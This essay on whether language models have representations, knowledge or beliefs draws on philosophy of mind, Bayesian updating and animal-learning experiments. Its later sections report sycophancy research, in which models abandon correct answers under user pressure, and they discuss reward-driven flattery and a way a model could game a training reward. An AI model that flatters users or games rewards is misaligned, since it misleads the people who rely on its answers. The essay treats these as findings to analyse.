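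Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, also treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a core mark of the states that theories of cognition set out to explain, but adds that the failure must count as one within the system's own organisation, not just in an outsider's judgement. This would distinguish a representation from what Wu calls a statistical encoding, a compressed record of regularities in the training data. It is hard to say what observation would show that a network meets this demanding standard. By contrast, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's third criterion redundant for its purposes, but its subject is belief in particular, and a belief is already the kind of thing that is true or false.

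Harding's third criterion is worth keeping, but it doesn't rule out the firing pin either. If someone drops an old gun, the pin can jump forward and fire it as though someone had pulled the trigger. By the standard just described, the pin has then misrepresented the trigger, so something else must explain why it sounds absurd to call the pin a representation.

### Describing and directing

Any information a gun's firing pin carries leads directly to a single response, and nothing in the gun could use that information for anything else. Many states in animals are like this to some extent, including some that philosophers call representations.

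Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) is about representations that both describe a situation and direct a response to it. She named them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One of her examples is a hen's food call, which signals that there is food here and directs the chicks to come and eat it. The chicks respond without first forming a view about where the food is and then deciding what to do given their hunger. Millikan thought that such states are more basic than purely descriptive ones, which affect action only when the animal combines them with something it wants.

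A honeybee's dance works in a similar way. Its angle and duration vary with the direction and distance of the nectar, and the bees that follow it fly to the place it indicates. The dance can be wrong and can send bees somewhere they have never been, which makes it far richer than a firing pin, but it still leads to only one kind of action. Yetman excludes such cases because he restricts his account to states whose function is to fit the world rather than change it.

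Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) describes *decoupled representations*, which track some feature of the world without being tied to a particular response. A cockroach that runs from a sudden puff of air lacks such a representation. The puff usually means a predator is approaching, but the cockroach relies on this one cue and responds to it in only one way. A person who hears that it will rain tomorrow may take an umbrella, move a picnic indoors, leave the garden unwatered or do nothing. In Sterelny's "hostile world", predators, prey and rivals hide or fake the signs an animal relies on, which favours animals that can recognise the same situation by several signs.

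The number of cues that lead to a state can therefore vary separately from the number of actions the state can serve. An animal might recognise a leopard by its shape, its smell or the cries of neighbouring animals, and respond only by climbing a tree. A weather forecast is a single cue, but the person who hears it can use it in many ways. Nobody could name the exact number of cues or actions at which a reflex becomes a representation, so the contrast is better treated as a scale, with the firing pin at the bottom in both respects.

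For a language model, the cues are the different ways a prompt can raise a subject, and the actions are the tasks in which the model uses the information. O'Neill and colleagues trained small models on one repeated sentence, and these models could often recite a fact about zorvathine without being able to apply it. By Sterelny's standard, the training had produced something close to a single response.

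This also helps with another disagreement between Harding and Yetman. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so a pattern of activations might represent a word's part of speech only for judging grammar. Yetman objects that a representation ought to help explain behaviour in every task where the feature matters. The two positions are compatible if we apply Harding's criteria to each task in turn. The more tasks in which the same state meets them, the closer it comes to meeting Yetman's requirement.

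Counting tasks can mislead, though, because a critic could fairly say that answering a question about Paris in English, in French and in capital letters is one response in three formats rather than three uses of a fact. Stronger evidence is that a state's effect depends on what other information the system has. The forecast leads one person to cancel a picnic and another to put off watering the garden because they have different plans, whereas the puff of air makes a cockroach run whatever else may be true.

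### Maha fetches the children

An observer sees only actions, and can infer little from one successful action about the state behind it. Yetman illustrates this with an imaginary driver, Maha, who is driving home from work along a memorised route when her partner phones and asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. Some time later, she arrives home with the children.

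Maha could have found the school in several ways. The natural explanation is that she used a map, either on her phone or in her head. She could also have tried one road after another until she came across the school, or taken every right turn, if the streets are laid out so that this leads there from any starting point. Yetman adds that she need not have had this rule in mind. She may find right turns more comfortable and make them out of habit when she is lost, in which case her driving would conform to the rule without being guided by it.

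Failure would be equally hard to interpret. If Maha comes home without the children, her map may have been slightly wrong, roadworks may have closed every route, or she may have been distracted. Yetman concludes that no behaviour is diagnostic of a representation. Whether a language model answers correctly therefore doesn't prove whether it has a representation or used one.

This is right about a single trip described only by its result, but more information about the trip can make some explanations likelier than others. Suppose the school is ten junctions away and each junction offers three ways on. There are then 3^10, or 59,049, possible routes of that length. If Maha arrives within twenty minutes, she almost certainly didn't find the school by trying routes at random. The habit of turning right would also get her there in time, but it would fail if somebody closed one of the turns or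 asked her to go to the dentist instead. If she succeeded under all these conditions, a map would be by far the most likely explanation, although her success would not strictly prove that she has one, since a sufficiently odd collection of habits could produce the same trips.

Researchers still have to decide which circumstances are worth varying. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT used a crude rule to judge whether one sentence followed from another. It relied on whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. The rule worked on common test sets, but it fails on a pair such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Yetman accepts that BERT's behaviour was robust only on the common test sets, so whether it meets his third condition depends on what one is trying to explain. This weakens the condition as a general test. Someone who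 wants to know whether a model understands sentences, and not just whether it will pass a particular test, has good reason to include such pairs.

### A hundred sentences

Gareth Evans showed how to make such tests much more precise in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so the language has 100 sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald and "Gb" that Harry is happy.

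Two people can both understand all of them for very different reasons. One has memorised 100 separate translations, as a tourist might from a phrase list. The other has an entry for each name and each predicate, and combines them. If somebody tests the two on every sentence in the language, they will get identical marks. But the causes of their answers have different structures, and these show up in what happens when something changes:

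| Change | 100 separate entries | About 20 shared entries |
|---|---|---|
| The learner hears ten sentences that between them use every name and predicate | Understands those ten | May understand all 100 |
| The speaker loses one entry | Loses one sentence | Loses ten sentences |
| Somebody corrects what "a" means in one sentence | Changes one sentence | Changes ten sentences |

The first row includes "may" because a learner has to work out what each part of a sentence contributes. Someone who already expects names to stand for people and predicates for their characteristics can learn ten sentences and then understand the other ninety without having heard them.

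Loss can be very strong evidence of how a speaker stores what she knows. Suppose that after an injury she no longer understands ten of the 100 sentences, and that all ten contain the name "a". If she had stored 100 independent entries and lost ten at random, the chance that the ten would share a name or a predicate would be roughly one in 870 billion. If she had a single entry for "a" and lost it, we would expect this pattern. Heal (1994) sets out the general requirement that each proposition in a theory must have its own element inside the person, and that the causal connections between the elements must match the logical connections between the propositions.

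The calculation assumes that separate entries are lost independently, but they might not be. If a phrase list were sorted by name, tearing out one page would remove all the sentences about John. Revision is harder to explain with a list. If a speaker learns from one sentence that "a" actually stands for Jim, and immediately changes her understanding of the other nine, having all her entries for "a" on the same page wouldn't explain the change, because each entry would still have to be corrected separately.

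Martin Davies, who developed Evans's idea, used revision to distinguish cases that are even more alike. A speaker with shared entries might have 21: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and a rule for combining them. Or she might have only 20, because each predicate's entry includes its own instructions for combining with a name. Suppose the language changes so that combining a name with a predicate now describes how someone used to be. A speaker with 21 entries can revise the one rule, and she will then understand every sentence as being about the past. A speaker with 20 has to revise all ten predicate entries, and for a while she may understand "Fa" to mean that John was bald and "Ga" to mean that he is happy.

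None of this requires the speaker to think about names and predicates. Wright (1986) distinguishes two readings of such a theory. On one, it lists what speakers implicitly believe about their language. On the other, which he associates with Evans, it describes their dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. The second reading is easier to apply to a machine because it leaves open whether the system believes anything.

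### Tacit knowledge in a network

Evans used the term *tacit knowledge* for what the speaker with shared entries has, and Davies later set out what a neural network would need to have it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's account to language models. Both place tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if its database contains the line "Paris is the capital of France", because an observer can read the line there. A network that merely gives the right outputs conforms to a rule, but it may conform to several. If it sorts pictures of cats from dogs, its answers may fit a rule about pointed ears just as well as one about slit pupils. The philosopher W. V. Quine had asked how anyone could tell which of several rules guides a speaker if all of them fit what the speaker says. Davies's answer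 was to look for structure in the causes of the speaker's responses.

Budding explains his three constraints with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". First, the network's inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant for sentences. Second, the network must have *causal systematicity*: it must use one mechanism for all sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is and another for all those about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would have as many mechanisms as sentences. Third, all the inputs about the Eiffel Tower must share a property that the network can use to send them to the same mechanism. Davies called this constraint syntactic structure.

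Davies thought that neural networks fail this last test. They record a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". He argued that without a shared property, nothing ensures that both patterns engage the same mechanism. Budding replies that identical patterns are not necessary. Language models give words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and this similarity can cause related inputs to go through the same processing.

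Both views have some merit. The objection is weaker against the first step of a language model than against the networks Davies had in mind, because a token's first list of numbers does not depend on its context, so the two mentions of coffee do share something at that point. But "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built" have few tokens in common, and for these Budding does need similarity. Similarity alone is not enough, because a large phrase list that always picks the entry most like the input would also treat similar inputs alike, even though it has a separate entry for each. The answers need to have a common cause, and the most direct way to test for one is to change something inside the model and see which answers change together.

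Budding's main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered the weights of GPT-J, a model much smaller than the largest at the time, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model usually gave the new location even when the sentence was reworded, and most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the changes did not always spread as they should and sometimes affected other facts.

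It is also evidence about only part of what Evans asked for. Different wordings of the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome mean the same thing, so they show that many cues can lead to one state. In Evans's language, the ten sentences that change together mean ten different things, such as that John is bald or that John is happy. The corresponding test for a model would be whether editing the tower's location also changes its answers about which river flows nearby and what language the ticket sellers speak. Budding mentions one such answer, in which the model placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower after an edit that moved the tower to Berlin.

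Even if a model passed such a test for thousands of facts, people could still dispute whether to call what it has "knowledge". People follow grammar rules that they can't state, and someone may use subordinate clauses perfectly without ever having heard the term. Their grasp of the rules helps them produce and understand sentences but is almost useless for anything else, such as marking a pupil's grammar exercise. Evans and Davies both saw this narrowness as a difference between tacit knowledge and ordinary belief, which people can use in nearly anything they do.

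## When information counts as knowledge: integration and revision

### Information that stays in one place

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used this narrowness as a test. Suppose a speaker's brain stores a rule of English grammar and uses it whenever she talks. A friend convinces her that if English has this rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, even though her brain contains both premises, whereas a linguist who believes English has the rule probably will.

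Stich called states like the stored rule *subdoxastic*, meaning roughly "below belief". They help cause beliefs but are not beliefs. People can normally report what they believe when asked. Beliefs are also, in Stich's phrase, "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. A subdoxastic state has few such links, and people can't report what it contains.

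The isolation works in both directions, as Stich showed with Bela Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz presented a pattern of random dots to one eye and a copy to the other. If he shifted a patch of dots sideways in one of them, the patch seemed to float in front of the rest or behind it. Some state of the visual system must register the shift, but it leads to little except judgements about depth, and probably nothing the viewer is told can produce it. By contrast, a viewer who *believes* that the dots have shifted could have learned this from the experimenter or an instrument, and could use it to win a bet.

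Gilbert Harman had instead concluded from such cases that even the stimulation of the retina must count as a belief, because perception involves inference and inference uses beliefs. Stich accepted that perception involves inference but denied that inference can use only beliefs. Likewise, if a neural network combines two pieces of information on the way to an answer, it doesn't follow that the network can use either piece for anything else.

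The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks that conscious access, rather than the integration Stich relied on, determines whether someone believes something. His blog post *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, drawn from his 2019 book, separates the two features with a pair of cases. In the first, a person would consciously judge that English has the rule and accepts the claim about Chomsky, but never puts the two together. Smithies calls her irrational and concludes that she believes in the rule, since otherwise she would have no commitment to draw the conclusion. In the second, a person draws the conclusion about Chomsky but would not judge, on reflection, that English has the rule. Smithies calls this irrational too, but denies that the second person believes in the rule.

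He may be right about the word "belief", but his two cases also describe the difference between reciting a fact and using it. The small models that O'Neill and colleagues drilled on a single sentence behaved rather like the person in his first case. Integration is also a more practical criterion for language models, because a tester can check whether a model combines one fact with another but not whether it makes conscious judgements.

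People don't draw every conclusion that follows from what they know, so integration can't require it. A teacher may know for thirty years that the Rhône flows through Lyon and then Avignon before it occurs to her that a boat could carry her from one to the other. Stich allowed for this by counting *potential* inferences. However, an inference that a system could draw but never does is hard to tell from one it can't draw, so a tester has to give the system a reason to draw it.

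### New combinations

*The Varieties of Reference* (Evans, 1982) places a similar requirement on all thought. Its *generality constraint* holds that a person who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* she has a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for every other thing *b* she can think about. For example, someone who can think that Paris is the capital and that Lyon is crowded must be able to think that Lyon is the capital, even if she doesn't believe it. A parrot that can only repeat one sentence about Paris doesn't meet the constraint.

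The phrase "every property" makes the constraint very demanding, since it is doubtful that anyone can think that Paris is a prime number. Evans restricted the constraint to combinations that make sense, but it is hard to decide which ones do. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and offers a new argument for a weaker one. Some weaker version is probably enough here, because a system that could recombine its information about cities only with other information about places would already have much more than a list of phrases.

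Language models pose a different difficulty because they recombine words so easily. A model will write "Lyon is the capital of France" or "Paris is a prime number" whenever someone asks it to. To test whether it also recombines information, we have to check whether it treats the new sentence as having different consequences from the old one.

Brandom's account makes a claim's consequences part of having the concepts it uses. Unlike his parrot, which is trained to say "red" when it sees something red, a speaker who has the concept of red knows, at least in practice, what would entitle her to call something red, what else that commits her to, and which claims it rules out. Many of these inferences depend on the subject matter and need no rule of formal logic. If Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, then Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and a person who can't see this hasn't understood "west".

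The standard objection, which Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed hardest, concerns which inferences count. If all of them do, a child and a historian can't share the concept of a capital, because the historian infers far more from it. If only some do, there has to be a way to tell which, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. The problem is less serious if grasping a concept is a matter of degree, since the child and the historian still share many inferences. But it returns when someone designs a test, because the most familiar inferences, such as the step from "red" to "coloured", are the ones already in the training text.

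### Changes that make sense

A system might combine its information freely and still never give any of it up. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the psychologist and philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a test for revision. He called a process *cognitively penetrable* if learning something new changes it in a way that makes sense given what the person learned.

Suppose the staff of an office leave the building whenever the fire alarm rings. The manager announces that an engineer will test the alarm at eleven, and when it rings at eleven, everyone stays seated. The sound is the same as before, so only the content of the announcement explains the change in their behavior. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, two equal lines seem unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. Even after a viewer measures the lines and is certain they are equal, one still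 looks longer.

A change in output passes the test only if the content of the new information caused it. For the pharmacy assistant that warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a tester could add a note to the patient's chart that she stopped taking warfarin last spring. The warning about the combination should then disappear. If the note gives only a new telephone number, the warning should stay. It should also stay if the tester replaces warfarin with another drug that prevents clotting, because the combination carries much the same medical risk. A reflex tied to the two drug names would get the telephone number case right and the other two wrong.

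The arm's long-latency reflex is awkward for this test, because its strength changes sensibly with the experimenter's instruction. Pylyshyn could reply that the instruction only sets up the reflex in advance, but a critic could say the same of the office staff, whom the manager has set to ignore the next alarm. A better test seems to be how many kinds of information can change the behaviour. Experimenters have found a few that change the arm's reflex, such as the instruction and the target of the movement. The staff would also respond sensibly to news of a faulty sensor, a prankster on the third floor or a real fire at eleven o'clock, even if nobody had prepared them for any of these.

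### Fear on a glass floor

People often fail these tests on things they plainly know. At the Grand Canyon, visitors can pay to walk on a glass floor more than a kilometre above the ground. They wouldn't step onto it unless they believed it was safe, but many tremble anyway. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler called the state behind the trembling an *alief*, meaning an automatic, habitual response that combines an impression (a very long way down), a feeling (fear) and an urge to act (get off). An engineer's report on the strength of the glass changes what a visitor believes but does little to stop the trembling.

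For Gendler, belief responds to evidence and alief responds mostly to habit and association. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* objects to using this contrast, or Stich's integration, to decide which of two conflicting states is the real belief. It argues that the states behind what people say are less sophisticated than philosophers suppose, and the states behind their other behaviour are more sophisticated, so both meet the criteria imperfectly. This argument has some merit. A man can sincerely repeat a claim about his own driving despite years of contrary evidence, yet adjust his grip on the steering wheel whenever he hits ice.

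A visitor who trembles on a glass walkway still has the information that the glass will hold. She uses it when she buys the ticket, reassures her children and keeps walking. A system can hold information in usable form and also have a reflex that conflicts with it. A tester who finds one phrasing that makes a language model give the wrong capital has therefore found a reflex, but hasn't ruled out that the model also holds the right answer in usable form.

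Some cases don't divide neatly into a belief and a rival reflex. Eric Schwitzgebel describes a driver who has read that a bridge on his route to work is closed. The driver says so when asked, yet he keeps setting off towards the bridge in the mornings and has to turn round. Schwitzgebel calls this an *in-between* case, in which someone has some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lacks others. Once an observer has listed what the driver would say, do and feel in various circumstances, there is no further fact about whether he "really" believes the bridge is closed.

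### Four standards for language models

Computer scientists routinely write that a language model "knows" something, often without adopting any criterion of this kind. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared that usage with the standard definitions of knowledge in philosophy and found inconsistencies and gaps. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask the narrower question of when something inside a model should count as belief-like. They look for an internal feature that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and helps determine the output. Each of their four standards can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

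| Standard | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The mark is mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer | The mark for "Paris is in France" comes out as "false" |
| Coherence | Marks fit together across rewordings, negations and combinations of sentences | "The cup is to the right of the dog" counts as true, "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
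| Uniformity | The model marks truth in the same way whatever the subject | One kind of mark works for cities and an unrelated one for plants |
| Use | The output depends on the mark in the way one would expect of a belief | Reversing the mark for "75 is bigger than 50" makes no difference to any answer |

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's beliefs to be accurate. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, since a sensible person with misleading evidence will have false beliefs. They chose accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why language models do so well, and because a tester can look up whether a sentence is true but would find it much harder to say which falsehoods a model should accept after training on most of the good text on the internet.

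Researchers can test accuracy only on questions with settled answers, and true answers to those questions have many other properties in common. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also easy to verify online and accepted by most people in the West. An internal marker of popularity could therefore be mistaken for a marker of truth. Coherence doesn't distinguish the two, since popular claims also tend to fit together. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two existing methods of reading such markers from a model's activations, and both failed on negated sentences.

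Requiring that a model use the information would rule out more states that only look like knowledge, but use is harder to test for a belief than for a point of grammar. If a model has marked "people" as plural, it should continue with "are", and a researcher who switches the mark to singular should see "is". A true belief has no such fixed effect, because it can help a speaker tell the truth or lie more convincingly, depending on whether the speaker is honest. What the model should output therefore depends on its other internal states.

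Uniformity looks like a different sort of requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein say it is partly for the observer's benefit. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, a researcher would have to find each way separately and could never be sure how to read the model on a new subject. But the model could still use its information about cities and plants together, if it had some way of connecting them.

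Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because they distrust its behaviour as evidence. An experimenter can learn how confident a person is by offering her bets or by paying her for accurate forecasts. A language model can't collect the money and may not care about it. This worry seems less serious than it did. In 2026, Smolin and Wilder gave models hypothetical bets and other requests, and for the most capable models a single degree of belief predicted most of the replies. Those models may only be imitating consistent gamblers, but even then their behaviour would be informative.

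The larger omission is that all four standards describe a model at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the usual Bayesian rule for revising beliefs but leave open whether a language model must follow anything like it. They point out that philosophers disagree more about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one time, and that researchers had no good way of measuring the change inside a model. Those were fair reasons for caution in 2024, but a model could meet all four standards when a conversation begins and still drop its answer two messages later because the user swore at it.

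### Judging from the outside

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that having a belief means having certain robust dispositions, and that it doesn't matter what inside the believer produces them. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to avoid wearing them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, to think a little less of a friend who buys a pair, and so on. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Someone is an extravert because she is outgoing, whatever it is in her brain that makes her so.

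Since some of the dispositions are conscious experiences, Schwitzgebel introduces a second notion, belief*, that doesn't require consciousness. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer when asked, often uses the claim when it is relevant to something else, rarely outputs a denial or a statement that it doesn't know, and generates the obvious conclusions from the claim together with its other beliefs*. This pattern must also stay fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against the claim.

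In March 2025 he thought that language models did not meet these conditions in general. OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.5 would prefer waffles to eggs on one occasion and the reverse on another. When he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element lies two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then counted along the row and ended the same reply with the correct answer, cobalt. But on Paris and other common knowledge, he found models stable and good at drawing conclusions. Both companies have released much stronger models since, so these examples are better read as illustrations of failure than as a description of current systems.

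The two approaches can disagree about Block's tape machine, whose dispositions match a believer's for an hour but which contains nothing that would pass the test of use. A superficialist can accept that the machine has beliefs or object that its dispositions are not robust, since its good behaviour ends when the tape does. The disagreement matters less for systems that someone could build. A model with limited memory could hardly have such a wide range of dispositions without some shared inner state to support them, and an inner state that affected no disposition would fail the test of use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* therefore looks at both inner representations and dispositions to act.

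In *From task structures to world models* (2024), the philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim grant that language models have *instrumental knowledge*, a set of abilities to carry out tasks. They contrast it with people's *worldly knowledge*, which they connect with structured models of how things in the world are arranged and affect one another. A system with enough instrumental knowledge can finish a story about a tray of glasses on a moving train. A system with worldly knowledge would have something like a model of the tray, including weights and edges, and could use it to work out what happens if the train brakes.

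Yildirim and Paul expect language models to recover worldly knowledge to different degrees, because a world model takes resources to build and a system will tend to build only as much of one as its tasks require. Schwitzgebel could credit a system with belief* on the strength of its dispositions alone, however it acquired them, whereas Yildirim and Paul want to know whether the abilities come from a model of the world. Their distinction is least clear when the abilities are broadest, since a set of abilities that covers every question about trays and trains is hard to explain without something that functions as such a model.

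### How far an answer should move

Schwitzgebel's last condition asks for stability and also for change when the evidence calls for it. These demands can seem to conflict. If a model abandons its answer after a challenge, one critic will say that it never knew the answer, and if it holds on, another will say that it can't learn. Bayes's rule shows how the demands fit together:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

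The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. Suppose that a model finished its training in 2025 and gives odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, that Malabo is the capital of Equatorial Guinea. A user now pastes in what looks like an official decree moving the capital to Ciudad de la Paz. Say that such a text would turn up in 90 percent of conversations like this one if the capital had moved, and in 5 percent if it hadn't, because people do invent documents. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.90, or 1/18, and

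9 × 1/18 = 0.5

Odds of 0.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. The model should now assign a probability of about 0.67 to Malabo no longer being the capital.

Another user has no information about Equatorial Guinea and writes, "No, that's wrong." He would have written this whether or not the answer was right, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the probability stays at 0.9. Adding capital letters would not change this.

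Most users are somewhere in between. Suppose a user knows a little geography and objects to 60 percent of wrong answers and 30 percent of right ones. Her objection has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and should lower the probability that the answer is right from 0.9 to about 0.82. If she then repeats it four times, the repetitions add no new evidence, since someone who objects once will usually keep objecting. A model that treated all five messages as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1/2 each time and end up at a probability of 0.22. This is one way persistence alone could lead a model to abandon a correct answer, even if it weighs a single objection perfectly.

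How much a model should change its confidence also depends on how confident it was at the start. If it gives odds of 9,999 to 1 that Paris is the capital of France, a decree of the same quality naming Lyon should leave it more than 99.8 percent confident. A model can be right to keep its answer about Paris and give up its answer about Malabo, even if the documents contradicting them are equally good. Resistance to challenge is therefore not by itself a sign of knowledge, and this also applies when researchers plant false facts in a model to see whether they survive an argument.

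One can write two very short programs that never need to read the challenge. The first answers every objection with "I stand by my answer". The second answers every objection with "You're right, I apologise" and adopts whatever the user proposed. Each has tied an output to a cue, the objection, and the content of the objection has no effect. The first program will look admirably firm against people who are wrong, and the second will look admirably open-minded with people who are right. To catch them, a tester has to vary the evidence. Taking logarithms turns Bayes's rule into a sum:

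log odds after = log odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

The shift in an ideal reasoner's log odds therefore rises one for one with the strength of the evidence, whereas each program's response stays the same however strong the evidence is.

The calculation is idealised. Real objections don't come with likelihood ratios, and two sensible people may disagree about how often strangers forge decrees. A model's words can also differ from its estimate, just as a polite shop assistant may agree with a customer she thinks is mistaken. But an experimenter can avoid many of these problems by controlling how reliable a source is and asking for a probability as well as an answer.

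### Evidence and pressure in experiments

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how models revise their answers after receiving advice. A model chose between two answers to a factual question, such as the latitude of a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and chose again. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was neutral. The experimenters showed the model its first answer during the second choice in some trials and hid it in others.

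Under Bayes's rule, advice from someone who is right 70 percent of the time should shift the log odds by the same amount whether it supports or opposes an answer. Starting from odds of 9 to 1, agreement raises the probability to about 0.95 and disagreement lowers it to about 0.79. Seeing one's own earlier answer should make no difference, because it adds no evidence about the city. But the models Kumaran and colleagues tested (Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview) gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. They also became more confident in an answer and less willing to change it when they could see that they had given it.

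The same models were therefore too stubborn in one respect and too yielding in another, so a single scale from stubborn to yielding can't describe them. The advice affected their responses, so these weren't pure reflexes, but part of each response depended on something irrelevant to the question.

Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with its user *sycophancy*, a term that can blur the difference between yielding and learning. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put mathematical and medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then contradicted each answer, arguing for the right one if the model had been wrong and for a wrong one if it had been right. The models changed their answers in 58 percent of cases, going from wrong to right in about 44 percent of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15 percent.

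A model with no judgement could also produce those totals, with three answers corrected for every one spoiled. Suppose a model starts with 750 wrong answers out of 1,000 and gives way to 58 percent of challenges, regardless of their content. It will correct 435 answers and spoil 145, which is almost exactly the same result. To rule this out, one has to compare how often a model gives up right answers with how often it gives up wrong ones.

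Fanous and colleagues also varied the form of the challenge, from a bare contradiction to one with an invented citation and abstract. The challenges with citations produced the highest rate of changes from right to wrong answers. Such changes could mislead a doctor who relies on the model, but they aren't clearly failures to respond to evidence. A citation is normally evidence, and a model that can't look it up, like a reader without a library, has to estimate how likely the user is to have made it up.

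Kim and Khashabi separated content from social setting more cleanly in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025). They presented language models with an answer and a counterargument in two settings. In one, a user raised the counterargument in reply to the model's own answer. In the other, the model saw both positions together and judged between them. Models endorsed the counterargument more often when a user raised it in conversation. Because the content was the same, the difference must come from the setting. Detailed reasoning also made a challenge more persuasive, even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual objections swayed the models more than formal critiques did, even when the casual objections gave no reason.

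Changing one's mind because of detailed but mistaken reasoning is harder to judge than doing so because of a casual objection. Someone who can't find the error in an argument has some reason to take it seriously, whereas an objection's chatty tone is no reason to change one's mind.

Another way to isolate the effect of user pressure is to check a model's estimates against its own stated probabilities. Atwell and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Sycophancy as Deviations from Bayesian Rationality in LLMs*, asked models how likely an outcome was and how much a piece of evidence should count. They used Bayes's rule to calculate the probability those answers implied, and compared it with the one the models gave after seeing the evidence. The models did not follow the rule very well even without a user's opinion, and adding one pushed their estimates towards whatever the user favoured. In a few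 cases this brought an estimate closer to what the rule required, so agreement with the user and bad reasoning need separate measurements.

All these experiments used models that their developers have since replaced, so the rates may be quite different now. A simple combination of their designs would test a current model more directly. An experimenter could make the same claim politely or angrily, with or without the decree about Equatorial Guinea. A model that starts at 0.9 and responds only to evidence should end near 0.33 with the decree and stay at 0.9 without it, whatever the tone.

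Such a test would also help developers who want to train sycophancy out of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, and the company partly blamed a training reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The obvious remedy is to reward a model for keeping correct answers under challenge, but the training examples also need to include users who are right and whose messages contain the reasons they are right. If the users are always wrong, a model can earn the full reward by never changing its answers.

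## Tests borrowed from animal learning

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because it expects the food, or because training has tied pressing to the sight of the lever. The rat can't explain why it pressed, so psychologists had to find situations in which the two causes lead to different behaviour. Researchers can ask a language model why it did something, but the reply is also a trained output, so the animal experiments are useful for models too.

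Most of these experiments have three stages. An animal learns one thing, it separately learns a second, and the experimenter then checks whether the animal combines them before it can find the right response by trial and error.

### Learning a maze without a reward

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists thought that learning consists of links between stimuli and responses, and that rewards strengthen these links. On this view, a rat that finds no food in a maze should learn little about the way through. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this in 1930 with a design that Hugh Blodgett had published the year before. Hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on.

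For ten days the third group made nearly as many wrong turns as the rats that never found food. On the twelfth day, after a single feeding, its errors dropped to about the level of the rats that had found food all along. Tolman concluded that these rats had learned the layout while they wandered and used it once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman compared what the rats had acquired to a map.

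A critic could reply that the experimenters slightly rewarded these rats by taking them out of the maze at the end, and that the food only made them more careful. Tolman also described an experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt that is harder to explain this way. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran through a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. The experimenters made them visit both arms equally often, then made half of them hungry and half thirsty. On the first trial after that, the hungry rats tended to choose the food arm and the thirsty rats the water arm. Equal practice at both turns can't explain why their choice depended on what they needed.

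### A light, a bell and a shock

In *sensory preconditioning*, an animal learns that two signals go together before either of them matters. Wilfred Brogden (1939) presented a light and a bell together to dogs 200 times. He then followed one signal, such as the bell, with a shock to the paw until the dogs lifted the paw when they heard it. When he later switched on the light alone, the dogs often lifted the paw, although no shock had ever followed the light. Dogs that had gone through the shock training without the earlier pairings hardly ever did, so general nervousness about signals does not fully explain the response.

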